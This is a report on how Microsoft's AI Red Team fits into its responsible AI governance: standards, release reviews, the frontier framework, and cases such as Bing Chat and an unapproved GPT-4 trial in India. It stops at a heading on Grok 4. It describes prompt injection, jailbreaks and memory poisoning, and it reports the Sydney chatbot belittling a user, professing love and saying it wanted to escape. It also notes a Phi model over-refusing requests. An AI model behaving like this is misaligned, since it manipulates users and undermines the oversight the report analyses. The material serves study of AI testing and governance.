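# How Microsoft's AI Red Team fits into the company's responsible AI governance

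## The rules and offices behind the red team

Microsoft's AI Red Team is a central group of specialists who attack the company's AI models and products before release to find out how they fail and how people could misuse them. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker or a careless user to find failures that ordinary tests miss. The team works within Microsoft's responsible AI program, a larger set of internal rules and offices. The main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard, and the Office of Responsible AI, under Natasha Crampton, writes the policies. How far the red team can influence a release depends on what the rules require of product teams (the engineers and managers who build and ship a product) and on who can approve or refuse it.

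*Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024), Susanna Ray's feature for Microsoft's news site, traces the term "red team" to US Defense Department simulations during the Cold War, in which red teams played the Soviet Union and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Computer security specialists adopted the term a few decades later. AI red teaming uses the same method to look for a wider range of failures. In an August 2023 security post, Microsoft included model theft, prompt injection (input that overrides a system's instructions), stereotyping, and the glorification of violence. Testers imitate ordinary users as well as attackers, because a chatbot can produce something harmful when nobody is trying to make it. They also have to repeat failed attacks, because a generative model can answer the same input differently each time and the next attempt may work.

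### Where the team came from and where it sits

The evidence favors 2018 as the team's founding year, though some journalists' accounts suggest 2019. Microsoft's 2023 post gives 2018, as does the team's own paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which adds that the team grew out of red teaming the company already did. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who heads the team, also gives 2018 in his first-person article for SC Media, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025). CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) says Siva Kumar launched the team in 2019, but in the reporter's words, not a quotation. His only quoted remark about 2019 concerns how the job would have sounded in an interview that year, which is consistent with the team already existing. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) dates such teams at Microsoft, Meta and Google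 from 2019 onward, without giving a separate date for Microsoft's.

The team first looked for conventional security weaknesses in machine learning systems. That changed when it got access to GPT-4, before ChatGPT's public release in 2022. Siva Kumar recalls in SC Media that the team's tools, processes and catalog of failures suddenly stopped working and it had to start over. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi, of Microsoft's AI ethics research group Aether, was leading studies of whether generative AI could harm people even without an attacker. According to Ray, the two groups joined forces and recruited a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. One team now covers both security and social harm, although Microsoft keeps its rules on the two subjects mostly in separate documents.

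The AI Red Team is part of the Microsoft Security division. The best evidence is in two job notices that place AI Red Team jobs there, Microsoft's *AI Security Researcher II* (2026), posted in July 2026, and Microsoft's *Principal AI Security and Safety Researcher* (2025). The 2025 notice is also tagged AEGIS, short for Artificial Generative Intelligence Security, a group within the division. An undated notice for that group, Microsoft's *Senior Software Engineer*, lists red teaming AI systems among the group's tasks but also says the new engineer would "partner with AI Red Team". It is therefore unclear whether the red team is part of the group or a separate team that works with it.

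The division is well documented, but it is harder to establish who sits above Siva Kumar. In a 2025 Microsoft profile of its deputy chief information security officers, Yonatan Zunger, the deputy for AI, described a team that does AI research, responds to incidents, and tests and vets all generative AI software before it ships. The overlap with AEGIS makes Zunger a plausible superior, but this is a guess, because the profile does not mention the AI Red Team.

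Ray reports that the AI Red Team is separate from the people who build the technology. CSO Online reports that it also remains a separate organization from Microsoft's traditional cybersecurity red team, though the two work increasingly closely. Independence from the builders protects the AI Red Team's judgment but gives it no power over what the builders then do.

### What the 2022 Standard requires

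Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and published the second, v2, in June 2022. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) presented the standard as specific guidance that went beyond the high-level principles then common in AI. The standard has six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These break down into 17 goals. Most goals break down further into numbered requirements, the steps a product team has to take, and many requirements come with recommended tools and practices.

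Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) covers some of the principles in more detail than others. Accountability has five goals and 26 requirements. Privacy and security has two goals but no requirements of its own, so teams have to follow Microsoft's separate Privacy Standard and Security Policy.

A product team starts applying the Standard by completing an impact assessment, a document describing the system's intended uses, the people it may affect and the harm its failures could do. Under requirement A1.1, the team completes it early, typically while defining the product. Under requirement A1.2, the team must then secure "all required approvals" from reviewers before development starts. The team's own organization identifies the reviewers through its compliance process, so this first approval need not involve a central office. The team must revisit the assessment at least once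 a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

The assessment also sorts systems by risk. If the answers show that a system meets the definition of a Sensitive Use (roughly, one that could affect someone's life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights), the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements the Office sets after its review.

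Red teaming appears only once in v2, as a suggestion rather than a requirement. Goal F3 concerns outputs that stereotype, demean or erase demographic groups, and Microsoft suggests "red teaming exercises" (item F3.4.2), among other tools, to look for such outputs. The document does not mention the AI Red Team, which was about four years old by then.

Version 2 does require testing that a red team could supply. Under the first reliability and safety goal, a product team has to define safe behavior for its system, set acceptable error rates, write an evaluation plan and carry it out. Requirement RS1.7 reads, "Document the pre-release results of the evaluation." RS2.1 requires the team to define predictable failures and their effects on people, and RS2.3 requires it to plan for unforeseen failures, including how long it would take to roll the whole system back. A red team is well suited to finding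 failures that the product team did not foresee, which then become predictable. But a product team could meet all of these requirements without using a red team. For RS2.1, for example, the recommended method is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in which a team lists in advance the ways each part could fail.

The public text of v2 doesn't mention the red team, but Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples before releasing it, so the version its employees used may have pointed them to the team. The Security Policy could also contain its own testing duties.

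Teams set "Responsible Release Criteria", thresholds their system is supposed to meet. If a system misses its criteria for human oversight, requirement A5.7 says the team must consult its reviewers and write a plan for "how the gap will be managed until it can be closed", but nothing in that clause stops the release. If a system cannot meet its reliability and safety criteria, RS1.8 calls for a reassessment of its intended uses and new documentation. RS3.4 explicitly gives the Office of Responsible AI the power to decide what happens when a Sensitive Use demands more than the system's normal operating range and the system falls short there. In that case, the Office "will review the results and decide how to proceed". A damaging red team finding therefore had no automatic effect under v2, and its effect depended on whether a reviewer or the Office acted on it.

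### How the rules changed after 2022

For three years Microsoft added to v2 instead of replacing it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), its annual public account of the program, gives the sequence. In 2023 the company formalized requirements for generative AI, based on the Standard. In 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on the newer risks of models that handle several media, memory that persists between sessions, agents that operate a computer, and agents that act with growing autonomy. In February 2025 it published the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy for models whose capabilities could threaten national security or public safety.

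The rewritten Standard, which Microsoft described in that report in September 2026, combines these layers. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on it. Its Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. A new Deployer Chapter sets out, for the first time in the Standard, Microsoft's duties when it deploys third-party AI applications internally or externally.

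The Developer Chapter distinguishes models, platform services (which customers use to build their own AI) and finished applications. Core requirements apply to all three. The first is to "know" the technology, which means the team works out which capabilities or uses need further assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents or sensitive interactions. For example, the makers of a chatbot that remembers its users and holds open-ended conversations with them would have to meet both the core requirements for applications and a new Sensitive Interactions Policy. That policy requires them to prevent humanlike behavior, set boundaries against emotional entanglement and add protections for young people. If the chatbot could book travel or send email, the requirements for agents would also apply.

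Microsoft can quickly add or revise a scenario without reopening the whole Standard, and it plans regular updates. This makes the rulebook more useful to the red team, whose job is to find failures that no rule covers yet, than one that changed little from 2022.

Microsoft groups both kinds of requirement under the verbs "map", "measure" and "manage". These come from the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which also has a "govern" function for policies and oversight. Mapping means identifying a system's risks, measuring means estimating how often they occur and how serious they are, and managing means reducing them. In Ray's account of these steps, the red team finds an issue and sends it to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how much of a threat it is, and then other experts and groups deal with it. Microsoft's 2026 report covers the AI Red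 Team mostly under "measure", as adversarial testing of novel, high-impact technology, but also lists red teaming among the ways the company maps risks. Either way, managing the risks falls mainly to other people. The 2025 recruitment notice describes the red teamer as "advising product teams on how to mitigate risks", which leaves the repair itself to the product team.

In September 2026, Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own MAI models, opened a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct to public consultation with *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Unlike the Standard, which governs what employees do when they build or deploy AI, the Code governs how the MAI models behave.

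### Who holds authority

Crampton's title is Chief Responsible AI Officer. The Office of Responsible AI writes the policies, supplies the impact assessment template and runs the Sensitive Uses review. Since 2025 it has also run an Emerging Technologies program. The program examines capabilities such as memory and computer-using agents before any formal policy covers them, and gives early guidance to the teams building them.

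The Responsible AI Council sits above the Office and holds oversight meetings every quarter. It is led by Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales, and division-level leaders under them put policy updates into practice. Within the product groups, responsible AI "champions" help colleagues apply the Standard day to day. Responsible AI leaders also report regularly to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board of directors. Microsoft describes the committee's role as keeping track of progress and bringing responsible AI into wider discussions of strategy and risk.

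The council meets four times a year, so it can't routinely judge individual releases, and the board committee is even further removed from them. Ordinary decisions must therefore fall to the reviewers and the Office. The vice presidents have the rank to make a division comply, but they also come from the divisions whose products the red team attacks.

The AI Red Team has no separate place in this hierarchy. It works in the security division, outside Crampton's Office, but is part of the wider responsible AI effort. Its staff includes responsible AI specialists, and in 2023 Microsoft described the team's security testing as part of a larger program of responsible AI red teaming. The team also cooperates with Crampton's Office. When Siva Kumar's team announced a network of outside testers in Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026), Crampton endorsed it as reflecting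 the approach behind the Frontier Governance Framework.

According to the 2025 recruitment notice, product groups are the "priority recipients" of the team's work, and its reports also inform senior business decisions. An undated Microsoft notice for another red team post lists the Office of the CTO among the team's customers, which suggests that its findings can reach Scott, one of the Council's two leaders. Both notices were written to attract applicants, so they may overstate the team's influence.

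Red team findings also inform the Office's choice of new policies, though more slowly. Microsoft lists AI red teaming among the practices that show it which risks matter most, along with threat modeling, customer feedback, incident response and outside research, and it applies those lessons by updating the Standard. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an AI system's memory, may be an example. Over the past year, the red team deepened its expertise in the technique, and Microsoft updated the Standard with threat modeling methods for agents that cover it.

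## How a product is tested and reviewed before release

A Microsoft product team first answers a few factual questions about what it is building. An internal tool uses the answers to set a risk level and sends the team the matching requirements. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company recently updated the rules behind this step, partly so that employees who are not experts in AI risk could use it.

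The people who want to ship the product answer the questions used to determine its risk level, which helps determine who later red-teams it. Factual questions help because a team can distort a fact less easily than an opinion about how dangerous its product is. Microsoft has also added quality control to this step, though it does not say what the questions are or how often the checks change a result.

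Microsoft stops some proposals early. Its Office of Responsible AI keeps a list of restricted uses, which are subject to specific limits on development or deployment. When the EU's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft added them to the list and added screening questions about them to its workflow tool, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

Some of the rest go to the Office's Sensitive Uses review. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of the following:

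- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritizes access to healthcare could
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alert system could
- restrict or undermine human rights, as computer vision in public spaces could by limiting freedom of assembly

Reviewers then set extra requirements specific to the product. For Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiology report, the main worry was that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings. To meet the requirements, the product team made the feature run only when a radiologist calls it up, and no draft can enter a patient's record without the radiologist's approval.

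### Who tests what

Next the team maps the product's risks. Microsoft keeps a central catalog of dozens of risks, including security, privacy and psychological harm, and each team works out which ones matter most for its product. For the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, the developers concentrated on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. For MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model, the developers considered a broader range of harmful content, as well as cyber misuse and the risks of agents. When engineers model threats to an agent, they also work out how someone could misuse its tools or widen its permissions.

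Red teaming is part of this search. Microsoft called it "the first step in identifying potential harms" when announcing the AI Red Team's paper on 100 products. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, gives the clearest account of who does it. The AI Red Team manually tests the models and products that Microsoft designates as high risk. Product teams generally red-team everything else themselves, and reviewers check that work when they assess whether the product is ready to launch. The AI Red Team and product teams both use automated tools such as PyRIT, an open-source Microsoft program that expands a tester's first prompts into many variations and scores the outputs.

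The AI Red Team carries out roughly a hundred operations a year, while thousands of generative AI releases go through review, so most products are red-teamed by the people who build them. The "high risk" designation therefore matters a great deal, but Microsoft's filing doesn't define it for this purpose. The company's choice of cases suggests that novelty counts for a lot. The AI Red Team tested every Phi model released in 2024, although these models are small. Copilot Health, which answers people's medical questions, went through a Sensitive Uses review, yet Microsoft credits its red teaming to the product's own team and does not mention the AI Red Team. Qualifying as a Sensitive Use may not be enough to bring in independent attackers.

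The Sensitive Uses reviewers can arrange such attacks themselves. For Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Copilot released in 2024, they coordinated tests by internal and external red teams. The testers attacked the underlying model, GPT-4o, and the finished application, with and without added safeguards. This let them distinguish the model's own capabilities from the effects of the safeguards. One risk was that the system might mimic a real person's voice, so the product team added a mechanism that blocks output too different from the voices Copilot offers.

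### From a failure to a failure rate

When a red team gets a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, it shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. In the AI Red Team's paper, Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) attribute this problem to the unpredictability of generative models. They also distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking, which scores a system on a fixed set of tests for known harms. Red teaming is most useful for harms that don't have such tests yet.

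Repeated attempts make a single success hard to interpret. An attack that works 1% of the time will probably fail on any one attempt, but the chance that it succeeds at least once in 392 attempts is about 98% (1 − 0.99^392). This example is from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers of "attack success rates", which are usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply.

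The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The first had 392 tries at each request, while the second was scored on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They put 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using no special attack but setting the model to answer more randomly. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. Earlier researchers had reported 31% for a single try at each request and 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks, but they used a different judge, so the comparison is rough.

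Badly chosen test prompts can also distort the results. Only one of ten prompts that the earlier researchers used to test for political misuse asked for something that would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, often another AI model, can introduce a further error. In an example from the paper, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. If it catches 90% of the first system's failures but wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers, it will report a failure rate of 60%. If it catches 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, it will report 46%. The second system would then look safer, even though both fail equally often.

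This affects measurement, the next step at Microsoft after red teaming. It doesn't undermine red teaming as a search for failures, which the researchers accept as a kind of "existence proof" that needs no numbers. To measure harm, Microsoft has one AI model play a hostile user and hold many conversations with the product. Another model labels the harmful outputs, following instructions from human experts, and the metric is the share of outputs labeled harmful.

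Microsoft compares the AI judge's labels with human labels and corrects the process where needed. That helps, but Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately on each system, because in their example an overall accuracy of 80% hid the problem. Microsoft acknowledges significant "validity gaps" in common red teaming metrics and in the use of AI judges. Its new ASSERT framework turns written descriptions of how a system should behave into tests, and builds on measurement work by the company's researchers.

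### Repair, approval and launch

The product team then reduces the risks, usually with several layers of safeguards. It can retrain the model, filter inputs and outputs, add standing instructions or change what users see. The MAI-Image-1 team, for example, found that the model could put children in a picture when the prompt only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter and accepted that this would also block some harmless images.

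Before release, experts from across Microsoft's responsible AI community review how the product team has mapped, measured and managed the risks, and they can add recommendations and requirements. According to Microsoft's 2024 article *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*, the experts also consider data from testing, threat modeling and red teaming.

Many products then launch in stages, which limits how many people an undiscovered failure can affect. Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 to selected customers first, then opened a public preview in August 2026. Copilot Health opened in May 2026 to selected US adults, similar to those who had taken part in the team's earlier user research.

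After launch, the AI Red Team retests some products around events such as elections, or when new attack techniques appear. Product teams must collect user feedback and address the problems it reveals. More serious reports go to specialists, who coordinate the repair and look for the cause. When they confirm a problem in one AI service, they open companion cases for others that use similar models. Microsoft uses the lessons to change its policies, its engineering practices and the scale it uses to rank reported flaws.

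### The Phi models and Copilot Cowork

The Phi family of small language models is a well-documented case in which red teaming changed the models themselves. Its developers used a loop they call "break-fix", in which they assembled safety training data, trained the model on it, and ran evaluations to choose release candidates. Red teamers then attacked the candidates, and the weaknesses they found shaped the next round of training data. After several rounds, Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average.

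Phi-3.5 added support for more languages, and Microsoft found that safety training made the model refuse harmful requests more often in several of them. Red teamers noticed that it sometimes refused in English when the request was in another language. A metric that only counted refusals would have recorded those answers as successes.

Phi-4 added voice input, and the team used red teaming to test whether the model would infer sensitive traits from how someone spoke. It did so in 27% of test prompts, most often guessing personality or country or region of origin. When the team added a safety message telling the model not to make such inferences, the rate fell to 0.4%. This comparison is more convincing than most because it is between the same model with and without one instruction. But the prompts were written to test for this behavior, so neither figure is an estimate of how often it would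 occur in ordinary use. The safety message is also not built into the model, so developers who download Phi and run it without the message may get something closer to the first result.

Copilot Cowork is an agent that can send email, schedule meetings and carry out other tasks in Microsoft 365. It qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because it can act on its own. The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team and identified the main risks as harmful content, poor accuracy or robustness, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a system's safety rules) and cross-prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

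The product team then ran the evaluations itself. Microsoft reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but it gives no figures or point of comparison. It also doesn't say whether the AI Red Team attacked Cowork or only helped identify the risks.

Cowork cannot reach data beyond the user's permissions, and it flags suspected prompt injections. It must ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. This exception makes the agent more convenient, but a successful injection could do more damage when an action has no final human check. Microsoft released Cowork through an early-access program in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

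### Extra steps for frontier models

Microsoft's most capable models face additional checks under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), updated in February 2026. The framework covers five capabilities:

- helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping someone carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks
- completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research
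- undermining human control, so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- manipulating people's behavior or beliefs at scale

Loss of control and manipulation were new in the 2026 version.

Microsoft starts by screening models with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It screens any model that falls under the frontier AI rules of the EU, California or New York. It also screens models, including other companies', that it fine-tunes using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. It runs the screening during and after the main training, after further training, and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months.

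A model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment that includes adversarial testing. Testers try to bring out its full ability, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, because a real attacker might do the same. They rate the risk from each capability as low, medium, high or critical. In the cyber category, a model is a medium risk if it partly automates phishing for an unskilled person, and a high risk if it gives people with low to medium skills meaningful help with highly destructive attacks.

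Microsoft can deploy models rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. Models rated high or critical need further review and mitigation, then another assessment to check that the risk has fallen to medium or below. The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They receive the assessments and a recommendation, which must include arguments that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The framework doesn't name the officers or specify how senior a delegate must be.

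If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause both development and deployment until it can. This commitment is stronger than anything in the public text of the 2022 Standard, but it is hard to apply to loss of control and manipulation. Microsoft is still researching how to test for these two risks and has not yet set thresholds for them, so outsiders have no agreed point for judging whether it should have paused.

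### Who can stop a release

No public Microsoft document gives the AI Red Team a veto. Kumar and colleagues describe the team as "tasked only with identifying risks". The Frontier Governance Framework requires red teaming but gives the team no role in the final decision.

Other people can stop or at least delay a release. The Office of Responsible AI can restrict a use altogether, and its Sensitive Uses reviewers can set requirements a product must meet. The Executive Officers can reject a frontier model, and some frontier models also go before the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft shares with OpenAI.

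It is less clear whether anyone can block the release of an ordinary generative AI product. In its 2024 article, Microsoft said its experts had centralized how releases are "evaluated and approved", which implies that someone can withhold approval. Its 2026 report says that teams submit their cases "to receive guidance", which sounds weaker. Microsoft doesn't say which expert has the last word or what happens if a product division disagrees.

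A product team can also stop its own release. The team behind Ask Microsoft, a customer service agent on the company's websites, runs automated tests for safety and for whether answers match their sources, and it halts deployment if the results don't meet a set threshold. A rule like this can't be applied to a single red team finding until someone measures how often the failure occurs. Until then, someone with the authority to delay the launch has to decide whether the finding warrants it.

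## Bing Chat and later tests of the review process

When a harmful AI product reaches the public despite a review process, testers may have missed the problem, the company may have released the product even though testers found the problem, or someone may have bypassed the review. The testers are at fault only in the first case, because in the other two they did their job or never got the chance, and whoever controls the release is responsible. Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023, is the best documented case and involved more than one of these failures.

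### How Microsoft tested Bing Chat

In the summer of 2022, Microsoft received the OpenAI model later released as GPT-4. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, recalled in an article by Chambers for Technology Record that the company immediately gathered testers to probe it. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's own account of the launch, dates this work to late summer and describes extensive red teaming with OpenAI. Working without any added safeguards, the testers tried to produce harmful responses, looked for ways to misuse the model and noted what it could and could not do. According to Crampton, the results helped OpenAI build more safety into the model and helped Microsoft plan safeguards for a version connected to web search.

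The finished product combined the model with search and safety systems. Each time a user sent a message, Bing Chat passed it to the model along with the recent conversation, the top search results and a set of standing instructions called a "metaprompt". The search results were meant to reduce invented facts by tying answers to published sources. Classifiers also checked prompts and answers for harmful content. If they flagged something, Bing could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary search.

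These safeguards all work from outside the model, perhaps partly because Microsoft had limited access to OpenAI's technology. Only a few Microsoft teams could see the models' code and weights, according to an agency summary of a Wall Street Journal report published in Lokmat Times.

Before the preview, a group Microsoft calls "a multidisciplinary team of experts" red-teamed the whole application in numerous rounds. Other testers used it without hostile intent and looked for shortcomings. It is unclear how much of this work the AI Red Team did. In October 2023, Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that it was still setting up processes for the AI Red Team to test every generative AI product the company rated high risk, so this requirement was not fully in place when Bing Chat launched.

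Microsoft also tried to measure how often things went wrong. By November 2022, Crampton said, the company had worked out how to measure invented facts. For harmful content, it already simulated conversations from templates its experts had written and used GPT-4 to judge them. This method could cover far more conversations than human testers could, but only of the types the experts had thought of. The new metrics Microsoft lists were for harms such as jailbreaks, harmful content and claims without a source, and a chatbot sulking or declaring its love for the user doesn't fit neatly under any of these.

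### What users met in the first weeks

The preview opened in February 2023 to people on a waitlist, and within days some of them were getting hostile or erratic replies. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, a Fortune article by Mollman (2023), recounts the most famous exchange, in which the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. A few days before that article, Mollman (2023) had reported that the conversation lasted two hours and left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

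Microsoft responded by limiting users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. The chatbot also began declining to discuss its feelings or the name Sydney. Jordi Ribas, the vice president for search and AI, said very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and lead to less accurate answers or an unintended tone. Microsoft called this "conversational drift" and said it had learned about it during the preview.

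The explanation is plausible given how Bing Chat worked. As a conversation grew, the model received more of its own earlier replies alongside the same standing instructions, so a strange tone in one answer could carry over into the next. The cap was a crude fix because it ruled out long conversations without changing the model's tendency to go wrong in them. In April, Microsoft was still evaluating other approaches.

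Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a similar comment in Axios by Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing: "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab."

Scott and Mehdi were right that testers could hold only a small fraction of the millions of conversations the public would have. But a two-hour conversation is an ordinary test, and a few patient testers could have held some. Microsoft also had reason to run such tests, because in 2016 it had withdrawn Tay, a Twitter chatbot, less than a day after release for posting racist and sexist messages. Semafor argued that executives should have known from such episodes that chatbots misbehave, especially when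 users provoke them.

### The warnings on Microsoft's own forum

Members of the public had already reported the problem. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature under the codename Sydney in India since late 2020. On November 23, 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user named Deepa Gupta posted some of its replies on Microsoft's support forum. The chatbot had belittled Gupta and said that reporting it would be useless. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know the product and asked whether this was a Bing issue.

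Fortune could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic, though they resembled those that Roose and others later received. According to Gupta, the chatbot turned rude after a comparison with another robot and got worse after a threat to report it. Provocation may therefore have mattered as well as conversation length, but a cap on turns limits only the length.

Mikhail Parakhin, then Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. If that is right, the complaints sat on a public forum and never reached anyone with power over the launch. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took the episode as evidence that Microsoft knew in November how badly the chatbot could behave and "powered through", but the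 evidence supports the less damning explanation.

So the hostile replies look mainly like a problem that testing missed. OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft before the launch that the service was unfinished, which is some evidence that Microsoft knew enough to wait and released it anyway. But a general warning is weaker evidence than a specific finding that the chatbot became hostile to users would be, and no public account shows a red teamer reporting such a finding before February 2023.

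### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board, a separate joint Microsoft-OpenAI panel for the most capable models, should have examined GPT-4 before any member of the public used it. In its statement to the UK government, Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021, when the two companies expected to need a thorough pre-release review of safety and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), though no law required one at the time.

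The companies set capability thresholds together. A model that crosses one must go to the board before its first release, or before someone deploys it in another product. Staff then prepare documents on how they have mapped, measured and managed the model's risks, including results from adversarial testing and outside evaluators where appropriate. The board therefore receives a red team's findings in documents that other people have written. Microsoft says the board has reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then does its own review of the model in the finished product, where it can check whether the added safeguards work.

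On paper, the board had power over deployment. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US Senator Warren and US Representative Trahan (2024) quoted OpenAI as saying that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". They asked what the threshold was and how the board reached its decisions. Microsoft had answered neither question in its statement.

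It is unclear whether the board still operates. The best evidence of its work is from 2023, and Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their ties. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement meant to simplify the partnership and leave both companies free to pursue new opportunities. The board could still have a role when Microsoft deploys OpenAI's models, but Microsoft no longer needs a joint body for frontier reviews because it can conduct its own under the Frontier Governance Framework.

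### GPT-4 in India without approval

Relying on New York Times reporting from June 2024, Warren and Trahan wrote that in 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of Bing in India before the safety board had approved it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also reports that the board had not approved the test, as did The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine's reporters also found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that users did not know which model they were talking to. These accounts may share sources among former OpenAI insiders, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

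Microsoft's change of answer is stronger evidence. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. After a former OpenAI employee's account and further press scrutiny, the company admitted that the tests had used an early version of the model. Madhyamam Online places the admission after the New Yorker article of 2026, but that date must be wrong, because Warren and Trahan were already writing about it in August 2024.

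When reporters asked about Sydney in February 2023, Microsoft also did not mention that GPT-4 had been added to the testing. It replied that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, which described only how the testing began.

The board's rules are hard to read as exempting a limited trial, because they covered a model's first release and its deployment in further products, and the people using Bing in India were members of the public. The trial bypassed review, and Microsoft's admission makes this the best supported of the failures around Bing Chat. More red teaming would not have prevented it. Testers from both companies were already attacking GPT-4 in the second half of 2022, but the trial went ahead without the board that was supposed to judge their results.

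OpenAI's directors were poorly placed to object. One of them, Tasha McCauley, learned of the trial informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told The New Yorker that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Hagey reports that in the same period Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that another director, Helen Toner, later learned it had approved only one. The directors could hardly enforce the safety board's decisions if they could not rely on hearing what it had decided.

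It isn't known whether the replies Gupta posted in November 2022 came from GPT-4 or an older model. If they came from GPT-4, the bypass and the missed warning are closely connected, because a board that had approved the trial could have asked for its results, and somebody would then have had a reason to read the complaints before the worldwide launch.

### Shane Jones and the image generator

In March 2024, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board of directors about Copilot Designer, the company's AI image generator. Jones had found that it could produce violent and sexualized images, sometimes from prompts that did not ask for them. Jones had first raised concerns inside the company in December 2023 and had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Microsoft referred Jones to OpenAI,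 whose DALL-E 3 model powered Copilot Designer, and kept the tool available.

Jones did not belong to the AI Red Team. CNBC, which broke the story, used the word "red teamer" but explained that Jones did not work on Copilot professionally and was one of many people who tested Microsoft's AI in their free time. The case therefore shows little about how Microsoft treats its official testers and more about what happens when a warning comes from elsewhere in the company.

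Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had robust internal channels for investigating them. Within days of CNBC's report, it had blocked some of the prompts that Jones had criticized. This case comes closest to a known problem that the company left in place, though Jones reported it after release. His experience doesn't show whether Microsoft's testers had found the same images before the launch. The speed of the fix suggests that Microsoft could have made at least part of it sooner.

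Two months later, in its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft described an outside test of Microsoft Designer, which also used DALL-E 3. NewsGuard, an organization of journalists that rates news sources, tried to get Designer to illustrate well-known false stories about politics, elections and international affairs. Of 275 images, 12% were problematic. Microsoft improved its filters and instructions, tried NewsGuard's prompts again and reported that 3.6% of the images were problematic.

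The improvement is real but easy to overrate, because Microsoft retested with prompts it already knew had caused trouble. A filter can block those and still miss differently worded ones. The test also covered political deception, not the violent and sexualized images Jones complained about. It does show that outsiders could still find a substantial failure rate in a Microsoft image tool, and that the company could reduce it once it had a specific list of failures.

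### Grok 4 on Azure

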